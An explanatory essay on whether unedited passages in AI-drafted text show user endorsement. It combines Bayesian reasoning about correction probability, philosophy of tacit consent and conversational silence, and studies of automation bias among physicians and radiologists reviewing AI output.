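# Editing effort and whether unedited text in AI drafts signals user endorsement

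## How edits to AI drafts become evidence about preferences

Learning from user edits adapts an AI writing assistant to its user. The assistant drafts an email or a summary, the user changes whatever seems to need changing, and software compares the two versions to infer what the user likes. Editing AI drafts is an ordinary task. Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that in November 2026 Google began extending Gmail's "Help me write" feature, which drafts and improves emails, to many more workplace and school users. Doctors similarly correct and sign clinical notes drafted by software that listens to their consultations.

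An edit is any change a user makes to the text an assistant drafted before using it. A preference learner is a system that infers what a user wants from the user's behaviour and adapts its output. Edits appeal to the builders of such systems because nobody has to ask for them, whereas the usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare answers and pick the better one. Edits are a form of implicit feedback, which is evidence about preferences that comes from ordinary use rather than requested ratings. The user who makes them also has a stake in getting the text right.

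Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe the process as a series of rounds. In each round, the user supplies a context, which may include a request, the text on the screen and calendar entries. The assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it. The assistant receives a penalty equal to the size of the edit, and the aim is to minimize the total penalty across rounds. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. After a substantial edit, it prompts the model to describe the preference that would explain the change (such as "bullet points"), stores the description, and retrieves it when a similar task comes up.

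The same data can also be used to retrain the model. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edited draft supports several kinds of training: the final text is an example to imitate, the pair of texts shows which version the user preferred, and the size of the edit works as a score. They call it an empty edit when the user changes nothing, and some learning algorithms treat this as confirmation of what they had already inferred.

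*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant for outreach emails that makes this kind of comparison. A language model compares the assistant's version with the user's and writes a short summary of the difference, for instance that the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," in a first message to Jack. For outreach plans, the summary also includes what the user kept. It notes that the user removed Tracy and Jack but kept others such as Tanya and Adam, who are both faculty members. The summary thus treats Tanya and Adam as evidence of what the user wants, although the user did nothing to them. They are an untouched passage, meaning a part of the draft that the user leaves unchanged in the final version. Whether the summary is right about them depends on why the user left them unchanged.

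### Edit distance

Most of this work measures the size of an edit by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. The units can be characters, words, or tokens (the word fragments that language models process); Gao and colleagues count tokens. Counting in words, take a draft that begins

> Dear Ms Shah, Martin has finished the budget.

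and a final version that begins

> Hi Priya, Marta has finished the budget.

Changing "Dear" to "Hi", "Shah" to "Priya" and "Martin" to "Marta" takes three substitutions, and deleting "Ms" takes a fourth operation. Fewer operations would not be enough, because four of the draft's words must be removed and each operation can remove only one, so the distance is 4. If the user changes nothing, the distance is 0.

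Edit distance is a rough measure of effort. Swapping two sixty-word paragraphs takes a few seconds with cut and paste, but it can add 120 to the distance, because the measure has no operation for moving a block and counts one paragraph as deleted and retyped. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, single out this weakness. They timed four accounting experts who each corrected the same 200 AI-written answers. Edit distance correlated with editing time at 0.68, and at 0.59 when the comparison also included the reference material the experts could copy from. Even the higher correlation leaves more than half of the variation in editing time unexplained.

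Edit distance leaves out the thinking users do as they review a draft. In *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, a study of people correcting machine translation, Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019) separate the effort of making a correction from the effort of spotting the error and planning the fix. Some errors are easy to see but laborious to fix, while others need long thought and only a few keystrokes. A user who reads a paragraph three times and decides to keep it has worked quite hard, but the edit distance is zero, the same as for a user who never scrolled that far.

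### An email with four faults

Suppose the two opening lines above belong to a work email. A project manager has asked the assistant to tell a colleague, Priya Shah, that the budget is ready and that Thursday's meeting has to move. The draft has four faults. It says "Martin" instead of "Marta". It greets a close colleague stiffly, as "Dear Ms Shah". The paragraphs are in the wrong order, with the request to move the meeting after two paragraphs of background. The tone throughout is too formal for a note between people who share an office. The manager corrects the name and the greeting, then sends the email.

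A preference learner that compares the two versions has clear evidence about the name and the greeting, but for the order and the tone it has only the absence of a change. If it treats that absence as approval, the next email will have the right name and a friendly greeting but the same bad order and tone. If the manager leaves those alone again, the edit distance, which Gao and colleagues minimise, will be zero, and by that measure there will be nothing left to improve.

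Why might the manager have left the rest of the email as it was? There are at least six possible explanations.

1. The manager approves of it.
2. The manager did not read it. Both corrections are in the first line, so nothing in the final text proves that anyone looked further.
3. The manager read it and did not notice the fault. Paragraph order is easy to miss when each paragraph is fine by itself.
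4. The manager noticed and put up with it. Repairing the tone would mean touching every sentence, for an email that will do its job anyway.
5. The manager would have fixed it at nine in the morning, but it was the thirtieth email of the day.
6. The draft changed the manager's mind. Having read the background first, the manager now finds that the natural order.

Approval is a plausible explanation for why people leave AI text unedited. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited scientific abstracts, some of them AI-written. They made substantially fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts, mainly because of properties of the text, such as its readability, rather than prior beliefs about AI. However, participants with doctorates showed the opposite pattern and changed the AI-written abstracts more, which suggests that the others left some text alone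 because they hadn't noticed its oddities.

People can also approve of a text as a whole while disliking something in it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write short paragraphs of political opinion. The researchers had an AI model write a version of each paragraph from the writer's own input, and told the writers to edit that version until it reflected their opinion. The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. When asked which version they would rather use, they chose the AI paragraph over their own 63% of the time. These choices surely reflect approval in part, but separate readers judged the AI versions more politically extreme, an effect that most writers said they did not want.

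Unedited text can also reflect low effort. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people revise ten AI summaries for a given audience. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for finishing too quickly and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign that those participants were not taking the task seriously. Participants also rated each summary before revising it, and they tended to make larger changes to the ones they liked less, but ratings correlated only weakly with edit distance (−0.32). The instructions had asked them not to spend too long on each summary, which will have discouraged editing, as a heavy workload probably does.

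In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) object to learning from edits partly because of the sixth explanation, that the draft influences what the user then writes. They report this influence even in tests where a language model played the user. In their own set-up, the user and the assistant write separately, and the learner compares the results.

### How much an untouched passage shifts the odds

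The learner cannot observe which explanation holds, but it can calculate how far an unedited passage should move its estimate, given how often users leave text alone in each case. Assume for now that users never edit text they approve of, and that they edit text they disapprove of with probability *a*, the correction probability. Here, disapproving of a passage only means preferring that it be changed. A user who would object to the order of the paragraphs if a colleague pointed it out counts as disapproving, even if they haven't noticed the order themselves.

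If a user would prefer 300 of 1,000 passages changed but edits only half of those 300 (*a* = 0.5), 850 passages are left untouched. Of these, 700 were fine and 150 are ones the user would prefer changed. The chance that the user would prefer an untouched passage changed is therefore 150/850, or about 18%, compared with 30% for all passages.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of disapproval. A passage that the user approves of stays untouched with probability 1, and one that the user disapproves of stays untouched with probability 1 − *a*. The ratio of these two numbers is the factor by which the odds change:

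odds of approval afterwards = odds of approval before × 1/(1 − *a*)

| Correction probability *a* | Odds of approval multiply by | Chance of disapproval, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4% |

Under these assumptions, an untouched passage is always some evidence of approval, and the strength of that evidence depends entirely on *a*. Crews searching for a sunken ship make the same calculation. When a sonar sweep finds nothing, they can nearly rule out the shallow water they searched, where sonar would have detected the wreck, but their estimate for a deep trench hardly changes.

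In much of the research on learning from edits, *a* has been close to 1 by design. Gao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated user, the language model GPT-4, which judged whether each draft met a preset preference and rewrote the draft only if it did not. An empty edit from such a user therefore means approval, except when a draft half meets the preference, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note is a grey area. Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of this set-up with a simulated user and then with people. The preference learners mostly helped in the simulation, but Gröner and Chiou concluded that they did not benefit the human participants. The final sample had only 30 people, so this is weak evidence about the methods themselves. But one reason they give for the gap bears on *a*: a language model does not tire, and probably puts more effort into its revisions than people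 do.

For a real user, *a* is the product of two chances:

*a* = (chance of noticing the fault) × (chance of acting on it once noticed)

Some invented numbers for the email illustrate why it matters to separate noticing from fixing. Suppose the manager has a 0.9 chance of noticing a wrong name and a 0.95 chance of fixing it once noticed. Then *a* is about 0.86, and if the manager had left the name alone, a 30% chance of disapproval would have dropped to 6%. Suppose the chances are 0.2 and 0.8 for the paragraph order, and 0.8 and 0.2 for the tone. In both cases *a* is 0.16, and the chance of disapproval falls only from 30% to 26%. The learner should infer almost nothing from either passage, but the two problems need different remedies. Drawing the manager's attention to the order would probably lead to a correction. Doing the same for the tone would achieve little, but a button that rewrites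 the whole email in a friendlier voice might help a lot.

Not reading and not noticing both reduce the first factor, tolerance reduces the second, and fatigue can reduce either. The product does not account for a change of mind. A manager persuaded by the draft no longer wants the paragraphs moved, so the formula counts the case as approval, even though the manager did not prefer that order before reading the draft.

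It is hard to tell the two factors apart from the final text alone. Röttger and colleagues tried to separate them with a second group of 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning about changes AI tends to make, such as making political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the AI text, which would make the second factor the more likely explanation. That conclusion goes a little too far for the purpose here, because a writer who knows that distortion is common may still miss it in a particular sentence.

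People also sometimes edit text they approve of. Koponen and colleagues had 33 translation students correct machine output and told them to keep as much of it as possible, but still judged 35% of the students' edits to neural machine translation correct but unnecessary. Some of those edits will have reflected the students' real preferences, which would be useful to a preference learner. Other edits have little to do with any fault in the draft. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-drafted clinical notes from 30,000 patient encounters and estimates that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. A clinician who adds a new laboratory result may have had no complaint about the original sentence.

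The formula is therefore a first approximation. If users edit approved text with probability *b*, the odds of approval multiply by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) instead. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1, the factor drops from 2 to 1.8, and the chance of disapproval rises from 18% to 19%. The correction grows with *b*. If a user edits approved and disapproved passages at the same rate, the factor is 1, and an untouched passage is no evidence of approval or disapproval.

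## What it takes for silence about a passage to count as endorsement

The calculation with *a* assumes that a user either approves of a passage or would prefer it changed, but real attitudes can be mixed. The manager who leaves the stiff tone alone does not like it, but is willing to send the email under their own name, and if challenged might even say that a work email ought to be formal. It is unclear whether this counts as approval.

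A user endorses a passage if they have considered it, judged it favourably, and could easily have changed it. An untouched passage doesn't by itself establish any of these. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when doing nothing amounts to agreeing. They wrote mostly about governments and contracts, but much of what they say also applies to a user reviewing a draft.

### Tacit consent

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the political philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) asked whether citizens who never promised to obey their government have agreed to do so by saying nothing. His example of real tacit consent, first published in a 1976 article, is a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. By staying silent, the board members agree to come on Tuesday, just as if each had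 said yes.

Simmons gives five conditions for reading silence this way. The manager's email meets some of them better than others.

1. *The person knows that there is a choice to make.* The board members heard the question. The manager knows that the draft is open to changes, but nobody has asked about the order of the paragraphs, and a manager who has not noticed the order has no idea that there is anything to decide.
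2. *There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.* The draft stays open for as long as the manager likes, and the manager can type. In practice the rest of the day's work sets the limit.
3. *It is clear when the period ends.* For an email, it ends when the manager presses "send". A shared report has no such moment, so software that compares versions on Monday may count a paragraph as untouched when its author means to rewrite it on Tuesday.
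4. *Objecting is reasonably easy.* Simmons imagines a board whose members can dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring. Changing "Martin" to "Marta" is as easy as saying no. Changing the tone is not.
5. *Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences.* Editing a draft rarely has any, unless, say, an employer insists on standard wording.

When all five conditions hold, people who object will usually say so, which means that *a* is high. But under Simmons's last two conditions, board members have still consented if they keep quiet because the chairman makes them nervous or because they might lose a lift to the station. That standard is sensible for his purpose, which is to decide whether they must attend on Tuesday. It is too low for a preference learner, because the fear of losing a lift is enough to explain why somebody said nothing. Ten minutes of rewriting is also a small burden,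 and avoiding it may be the only reason the manager left the tone alone.

Consent also differs from approval. Simmons distinguishes consent as an act, which creates obligations whatever the person feels, from "consent" as an attitude of approval. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the 1976 article, gives the example of someone who consents because being the only dissenter would be embarrassing. Similarly, a user could meet all five conditions and still dislike the passage. Simmons can ignore the attitude because he is asking about obligations, but a preference learner has to predict it.

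Leaving a passage untouched is usually not an act of consent. John Locke thought that travelling on a country's highways was tacit consent to its government. Simmons replies that the traveller is not expressing consent to anything, and that people confuse consenting with acts that only suggest a person would consent if asked. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* quotes Raz's own definition, under which an omission is consent only if the person believes that observers will understand it as consent. Users who don't know that software is learning from their edits cannot meet that condition. Their inaction may still be good evidence of what they would have said if asked, and the software can learn from it.

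Some philosophers set a lower bar for consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. By that standard, every unedited passage would count as endorsed, including one that nobody read. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can overturn. That is closer to what a learner needs, but it leaves open how strong the presumption should be.

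### Silence in conversation

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *Conversational Pressure* (2020) that when someone hears an assertion and stays silent, the others may presume that this person has not rejected it. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) summarizes this view and gives an example. Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody". Because conversation is cooperative, Charly can expect a correction. If Burcu says nothing, Charly may come away with false beliefs about both the song and what Burcu thinks.

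Goldberg says the presumption fails if the exchange is not a cooperative conversation, or if the listener has a good enough reason to keep quiet, such as the difficulty of objecting or the triviality of the point. Both exceptions apply to the email. The manager is writing to Priya, not conversing with the assistant, and the tone of a routine note is the sort of small matter that people let pass. A Latin maxim quoted in Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus similarly counts silence as agreement only when the person could have spoken and ought to have done so. The manager could have changed the tone but was hardly obliged to correct it.

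Lackey (2018), replying in *Silence and Objecting* to an earlier version of Goldberg's argument, says that such exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. People stay silent because they are tired or busy, or because they lack the power to object safely. They also ration their objections, as when parents let things go so that their teenagers will not tune them out. Other people, like a preference learner, usually can't tell which of these reasons applies.

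Lackey doubts that we can, in general, infer anything from silence. That goes too far, since even an *a* of 0.5 shifts the odds. Her argument works better against a fixed presumption that is equally strong for every person and subject. A learner that treats all untouched text as approved makes this presumption.

Klieber's own objection is that silence can express dissent. A woman tells her father that she is getting married, and he looks at her silently for an uncomfortably long time. None of Goldberg's exceptions apply, yet nobody would take this for a blessing. *Eloquent Silences* (Tanesini 2018) argues more generally that people who communicate through silence are not usually expressing acceptance. This objection matters less for drafts, because the father expects his daughter to understand his silence, while a user who skips a paragraph is not sending anyone a message. Klieber also describes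 a relaxed parent whose silence about a planned trip just means "noted". This case applies to drafts too, since a user may have no view about the order of two paragraphs, and leaving it unchanged then shows neither approval nor disapproval.

In *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (2018), Philip Pettit restates an argument from his 1994 chapter "Enfranchising Silence" that others can presume a silent person is happy with how things are only when laws and social norms protect people who speak out. Under a regime like North Korea's, people who say nothing about the government may be content or afraid, and the authorities can interpret their silence however they like.

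People who edit AI drafts generally have this protection, since nobody punishes them for retyping a sentence. But people also fail to object because of effort and inattention, not only fear. Pettit's argument needs to be extended to cover effort and inattention, which no law removes.

### Silence in contract law

In contract law, silence is almost never acceptance of an offer, as CALI's *Silence as Acceptance* teaches law students. In his commentary on the United Nations convention on international sales, Schlechtriem (1998) explains that silence indicates assent only in combination with other factors, and that a seller cannot bind a buyer just by writing into the offer that no reply means yes. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, notes that the buyer's silence is ambiguous even after such a notice. Unedited text would be ambiguous in the same way if a writing assistant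 displayed the message "We treat unedited text as your preference", because some users would edit more carefully and others would ignore the message.

LSD.law's *acceptance by silence* lists four exceptions. Silence can be acceptance if it has meant acceptance in the parties' earlier dealings, if the custom of the trade gives it that meaning, if the offer invited acceptance by silence and the recipient meant their silence as acceptance, or if the recipient takes the benefit of goods or services knowing that the other side expects payment.

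Taking the benefit is the closest match to sending an AI draft. *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent* describes the related case of goods sold on approval, where a buyer who keeps the goods beyond a reasonable time has bought them. But the buyer accepts the goods as a whole. Someone who keeps a coat has agreed to pay for it but may still dislike the buttons. Similarly, sending an AI-drafted email shows that the user found the corrected draft good enough to use, but it is much weaker evidence that they endorse any one paragraph.

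If the manager has corrected every stiff greeting for six months and then leaves one alone, that is stronger evidence of endorsement than it would be from a new user. Those corrections show that the manager notices stiff greetings and bothers to fix them, so *a* is high for greetings, but not necessarily for paragraph order.

### Tolerance, responsibility and authorship

Tolerance means leaving a passage one would rather have different because changing it is not worth the trouble. It can look exactly like endorsement, and the only thing it lacks is a favourable judgement of the passage. For example, a manager might read a formal email twice, know how to improve it, and send it anyway.

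Responsibility is different again, because people can be responsible for text they haven't considered. If the email gives the wrong day for the meeting, Priya can fairly blame the manager, whether the manager checked the date or never read that far. People can also sign text that they don't feel they wrote.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied this last gap in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one card themselves, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one AI-written card, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last unchanged. They then rated who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". Their ratings for the AI-written cards leaned towards the AI, and being able to edit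 made no significant difference. Yet most gave their own names as the author, and only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any one type of card.

A second study, with 96 people, replaced the empty box with a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time 71 people named the AI and 25 left it out. The studies also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the original effect came from the form. Participants who saw no need to label AI text often called the AI a tool. One thought it was fine to leave the AI out as long as the user reviewed the text before sending it.

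The most useful result on endorsement is that 23 of the 30 participants in the first study left the AI's name off the card they could not edit and had been told to publish. By Simmons's fourth condition, publishing that card was not consent to what it said. The participants also had little at stake, since the trip was imaginary and no friend would receive the card. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a signature as approval. People can also approve of text they did not write, as when a politician agrees with every line of a speechwriter's draft.

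### Three tests for endorsement

Three hypothetical questions help to separate endorsement from its neighbours.

- **Free change:** would the user keep the passage if changing it were free? Imagine a button that instantly makes any change the user has in mind.
- **Choice:** would the user choose the passage over an alternative shown beside it?
- **Defence:** would the user stand by the passage if somebody asked about it?

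The answers can differ for a single email. Suppose the draft also contained a sentence the manager never asked for, saying that the budget is "comfortably within our limit". The manager liked the sentence and left it in without checking the figures.

| Untouched passage | Free change | Choice | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone, which the manager noticed and tolerated | Fails | Fails | Passes |
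| Paragraph order, which the manager did not notice | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Sentence about the limit, which the manager liked but did not check | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The manager would press a button to make the tone friendlier, and would choose a friendlier version if shown one. But if asked about the tone, the manager would sincerely say that a formal email about a budget is appropriate. The manager wouldn't use the button to change the paragraph order, having no other order in mind, but would prefer a version that opens with Thursday's meeting if shown one, and would have no answer if Priya asked why the request came last. The manager would leave the sentence about the limit alone with either the button or another version available, and would find it lacking only when Priya asked what the limit is.

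How often a learner seems to be right can depend heavily on the test used. Suppose a user leaves 100 passages untouched. The user likes and would defend 80 of them, has missed a fault in 12, and tolerates but would still defend the other 8. Then 92 passages pass the free-change test, 80 pass the choice test and 88 pass the defence test. A learner that counts all 100 as endorsed is wrong about 8, 20 or 12 of them, respectively.

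None of the tests is reliable alone. Whether a passage passes the choice test can depend on how well the alternative is written, and a user with no preference might pick either. Choosing a whole text also doesn't mean endorsing every part of it, as the political paragraphs in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. In the defence test, a user may invent a reason to avoid looking careless. And if the draft has changed the manager's mind about the paragraph order, the order will pass all three tests.

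The choice test is the most useful for writing the next email, provided the alternative is realistic. It fits how the formula uses "disapproval", which includes faults the user didn't notice. The defence test is better for factual claims, because a user can like a sentence without knowing whether it is true. The free-change test is good at detecting passages the user merely tolerates, but passing it is weak evidence of endorsement unless the user has considered the passage.

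## Whether the user noticed the fault

A user can object to a fault only after reading the passage and noticing the fault. The chance of noticing, the first factor in *a*, depends on how long the user looks at the passage and how hard the fault is to find.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If a fault takes κ seconds to find on average, a reader who checks for V seconds finds it with probability

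1 − e^(−V/κ)

The formula assumes that the reader looks steadily and has no idea where the fault is. Suppose the project manager spends 20 seconds on the email to Priya. If a wrong name takes 9 seconds to spot on average and a bad paragraph order takes 90, the manager has an 89% chance of noticing the name and a 20% chance of noticing the order. With 40 seconds, the chances rise to 99% and 36%.

### Automation bias and complacency

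People often check a machine's work less carefully than they should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with something going wrong as a result. A manager who skims the draft because the last twenty were fine is complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a manager remembers the meeting as Wednesday, reads "Thursday" in the draft, and goes with the draft.

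Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error people make when relying on a machine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. If an email draft gives the wrong weekday for a meeting and the manager sends it uncorrected, that is an error of commission. If the meeting room has also changed and neither the draft nor the manager mentions it, that is an error of omission. The fault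 in the second case is a missing sentence, so there is no faulty passage for a preference learner to treat as uncertain.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of people monitoring equipment. Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew that the gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

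*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern when 120 medical students prescribed drugs for invented patients. Each case included one drug unsafe for the patient. Students missed it 49% of the time with no warning software and 8% of the time when the software warned them correctly. When the software failed to flag the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed it 78% of the time, although the researchers had told them to double-check the software against a drug reference. Interruptions and longer cases made no significant difference.

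The students who had no software to rely on still missed half of the errors, so people can miss many errors without automation bias. Learning preferences from edits requires the overall rate of missed errors, whatever their cause.

The experiments are good evidence that people check less when a machine seems to be checking for them, but we can't use them to estimate *a* for drafts because neither involved editing text. Skitka's students had a few kinds of event to watch for, and the medical students had a short list of drugs to approve. Someone reviewing an email doesn't know how many faults to expect or where they might be.

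Knowing whether the user looked at a passage would help only up to a point. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people consulted all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a similar result from an eye-tracking experiment with ten readers of breast X-rays. When AI software failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without the software. Their eye movements changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. Software that records how long a paragraph was on screen could therefore show that the user didn't read it, but not whether a user who did read it saw the fault.

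### Why fluent text hides errors

Clumsy wording often helps readers find mistakes. When a garbled sentence makes them stop, they may notice that the content is wrong too. Readers rarely get this warning from AI drafts, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. For example, "Martin has finished the budget" reads well, and only someone who knows that Marta did the work can see the fault.

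*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, an opinion piece, describes a paradox in which better AI may make fewer obvious errors but more errors that readers fail to recognize. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that people given one fluent, coherent recommendation put less effort into thinking of alternatives.

This is plausible but largely untested. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in medical diagnosis and found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. Some indirect evidence comes from speech recognition, which often fails by producing a word that makes no sense in context. *For the record*, a review of software for clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of the same notes,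 reviewers fixed about seven of every eight faulty notes, so *a* was about 0.88. That is far higher than the figures for AI-written replies below, but the reviewers may also have had more time or been more careful.

Omissions are harder to spot because, as *For the record* points out, the reader has to recognize what is absent. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* similarly notes that a clinician can't always see changes of emphasis from the generated note alone. The email to Priya could leave out the most important sentence even if everything in it were true.

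### Physicians reviewing AI replies to patients

The most direct evidence about drafts comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

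- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each of the four faulty replies without any edits. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each error. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that only one physician corrected all four errors and that the average physician missed two thirds of them. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

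Between 13 and 15 physicians missed an error, but only seven to nine sent the reply unedited, so four to eight must have changed something else in the reply and left the error in. Editing one part of a draft is therefore weak evidence that the user checked the rest.

A physician would presumably want all four errors corrected. Five to seven of the 20 physicians corrected each error, which puts *a* between 0.25 and 0.35. The factor 1/(1 − *a*) is then between 1.3 and 1.5, so leaving a passage untouched raises the odds that it is right by only a third to a half.

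Of the average physician's 18 replies, 14 were sound and four (22%) were faulty. About 2.7 of the four still contained their errors after review. Together with the 14 sound replies, that leaves 16.7 with no correction to a planted error, of which 16% were faulty. A learner that treated untouched text as approved would estimate that none of them were faulty.

These numbers probably reflect whether physicians noticed the errors more than whether they were willing to fix them. A physician who recognized ketoacidosis in a child would be very unlikely to let "stomach bug" stand, though one who saw a typo might not bother to fix it. If almost everyone who noticed an error corrected it, the chance of noticing was about 0.25 to 0.35, close to the 0.2 assumed for paragraph order in the email and far below the 0.9 assumed for the wrong name. The typo result is surprising because a typo seems like a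 surface error that readers catch easily, yet at least 13 of the 20 physicians left it in.

The version of the formula that includes *b* is needed when a user sends a draft unedited, because users often make small changes to good drafts. If physicians send 40% of faulty replies and 60% of sound ones unedited, the absence of edits multiplies the odds that a reply is sound by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

The study has considerable limits. No real patient was waiting for a reply, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. With only 20 physicians, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 20 runs from about 9% to 49%, which corresponds to a factor between 1.1 and 2. The four serious medical errors the researchers chose are also not a fair sample of what is wrong with ordinary drafts. Planting errors was still useful because the researchers knew which passages needed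 changing. Other researchers have planted errors for professional translators, and the same method could help calibrate a preference learner.

All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. A physician who hasn't heard about new vaccine guidance will get it wrong with or without a draft. Without a comparison group, it is hard to attribute the results to automation bias, but this matters less for estimating *a*.

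Clinicians can also ignore a draft completely, and they often do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three live deployments in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4%, among 75 health professionals in New York, although the software also produced drafts for many messages that got no reply. Where clinicians discard the drafts they dislike, they have already chosen to keep the ones they use, so leaving text in those drafts unedited could be stronger evidence of endorsement than in the simulation.

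### Ophthalmologists who noticed and let it stand

Users leave some faults in a draft even though they have seen them. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft by hand, and a third told the AI what to change. The doctors editing by hand changed only 34 of the 144 drafts.

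The doctors probably read most of the drafts they didn't edit. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each draft overall and 50.2 seconds on each one they edited, which implies about 21 seconds on each one they left alone. The drafts were roughly 60 words long, so 21 seconds is enough to read one, but since that is an average, the doctors may have barely glanced at some.

One doctor left in a draft's advice that patients wait one week before washing their hair because it was "not completely wrong", although the doctor would have told them to wait two. This doctor edited only when they strongly disagreed with the draft. Sharma and colleagues describe such cases as automation bias, but this doctor had noticed the difference and still preferred two weeks, so leaving the advice in was at least partly tolerance.

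Doctors who could tell the AI what to change altered 51 of the 144 answers, while doctors editing by hand altered 34. If doctors noticed faults equally often in both conditions, those editing by hand left some drafts unchanged despite noticing faults in them. The comparison involved nine doctors, so it is only suggestive.

The study had no planted errors, so it doesn't provide a value for *a*. Many drafts may have needed no changes. Other doctors, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated 7 answers from the hand-editing condition as harmful, compared with 14 from the writing-from-scratch condition.

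### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on what happens when people look directly at the evidence and a machine suggests the wrong answer. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating said to be from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

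| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Agreement multiplies the odds by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

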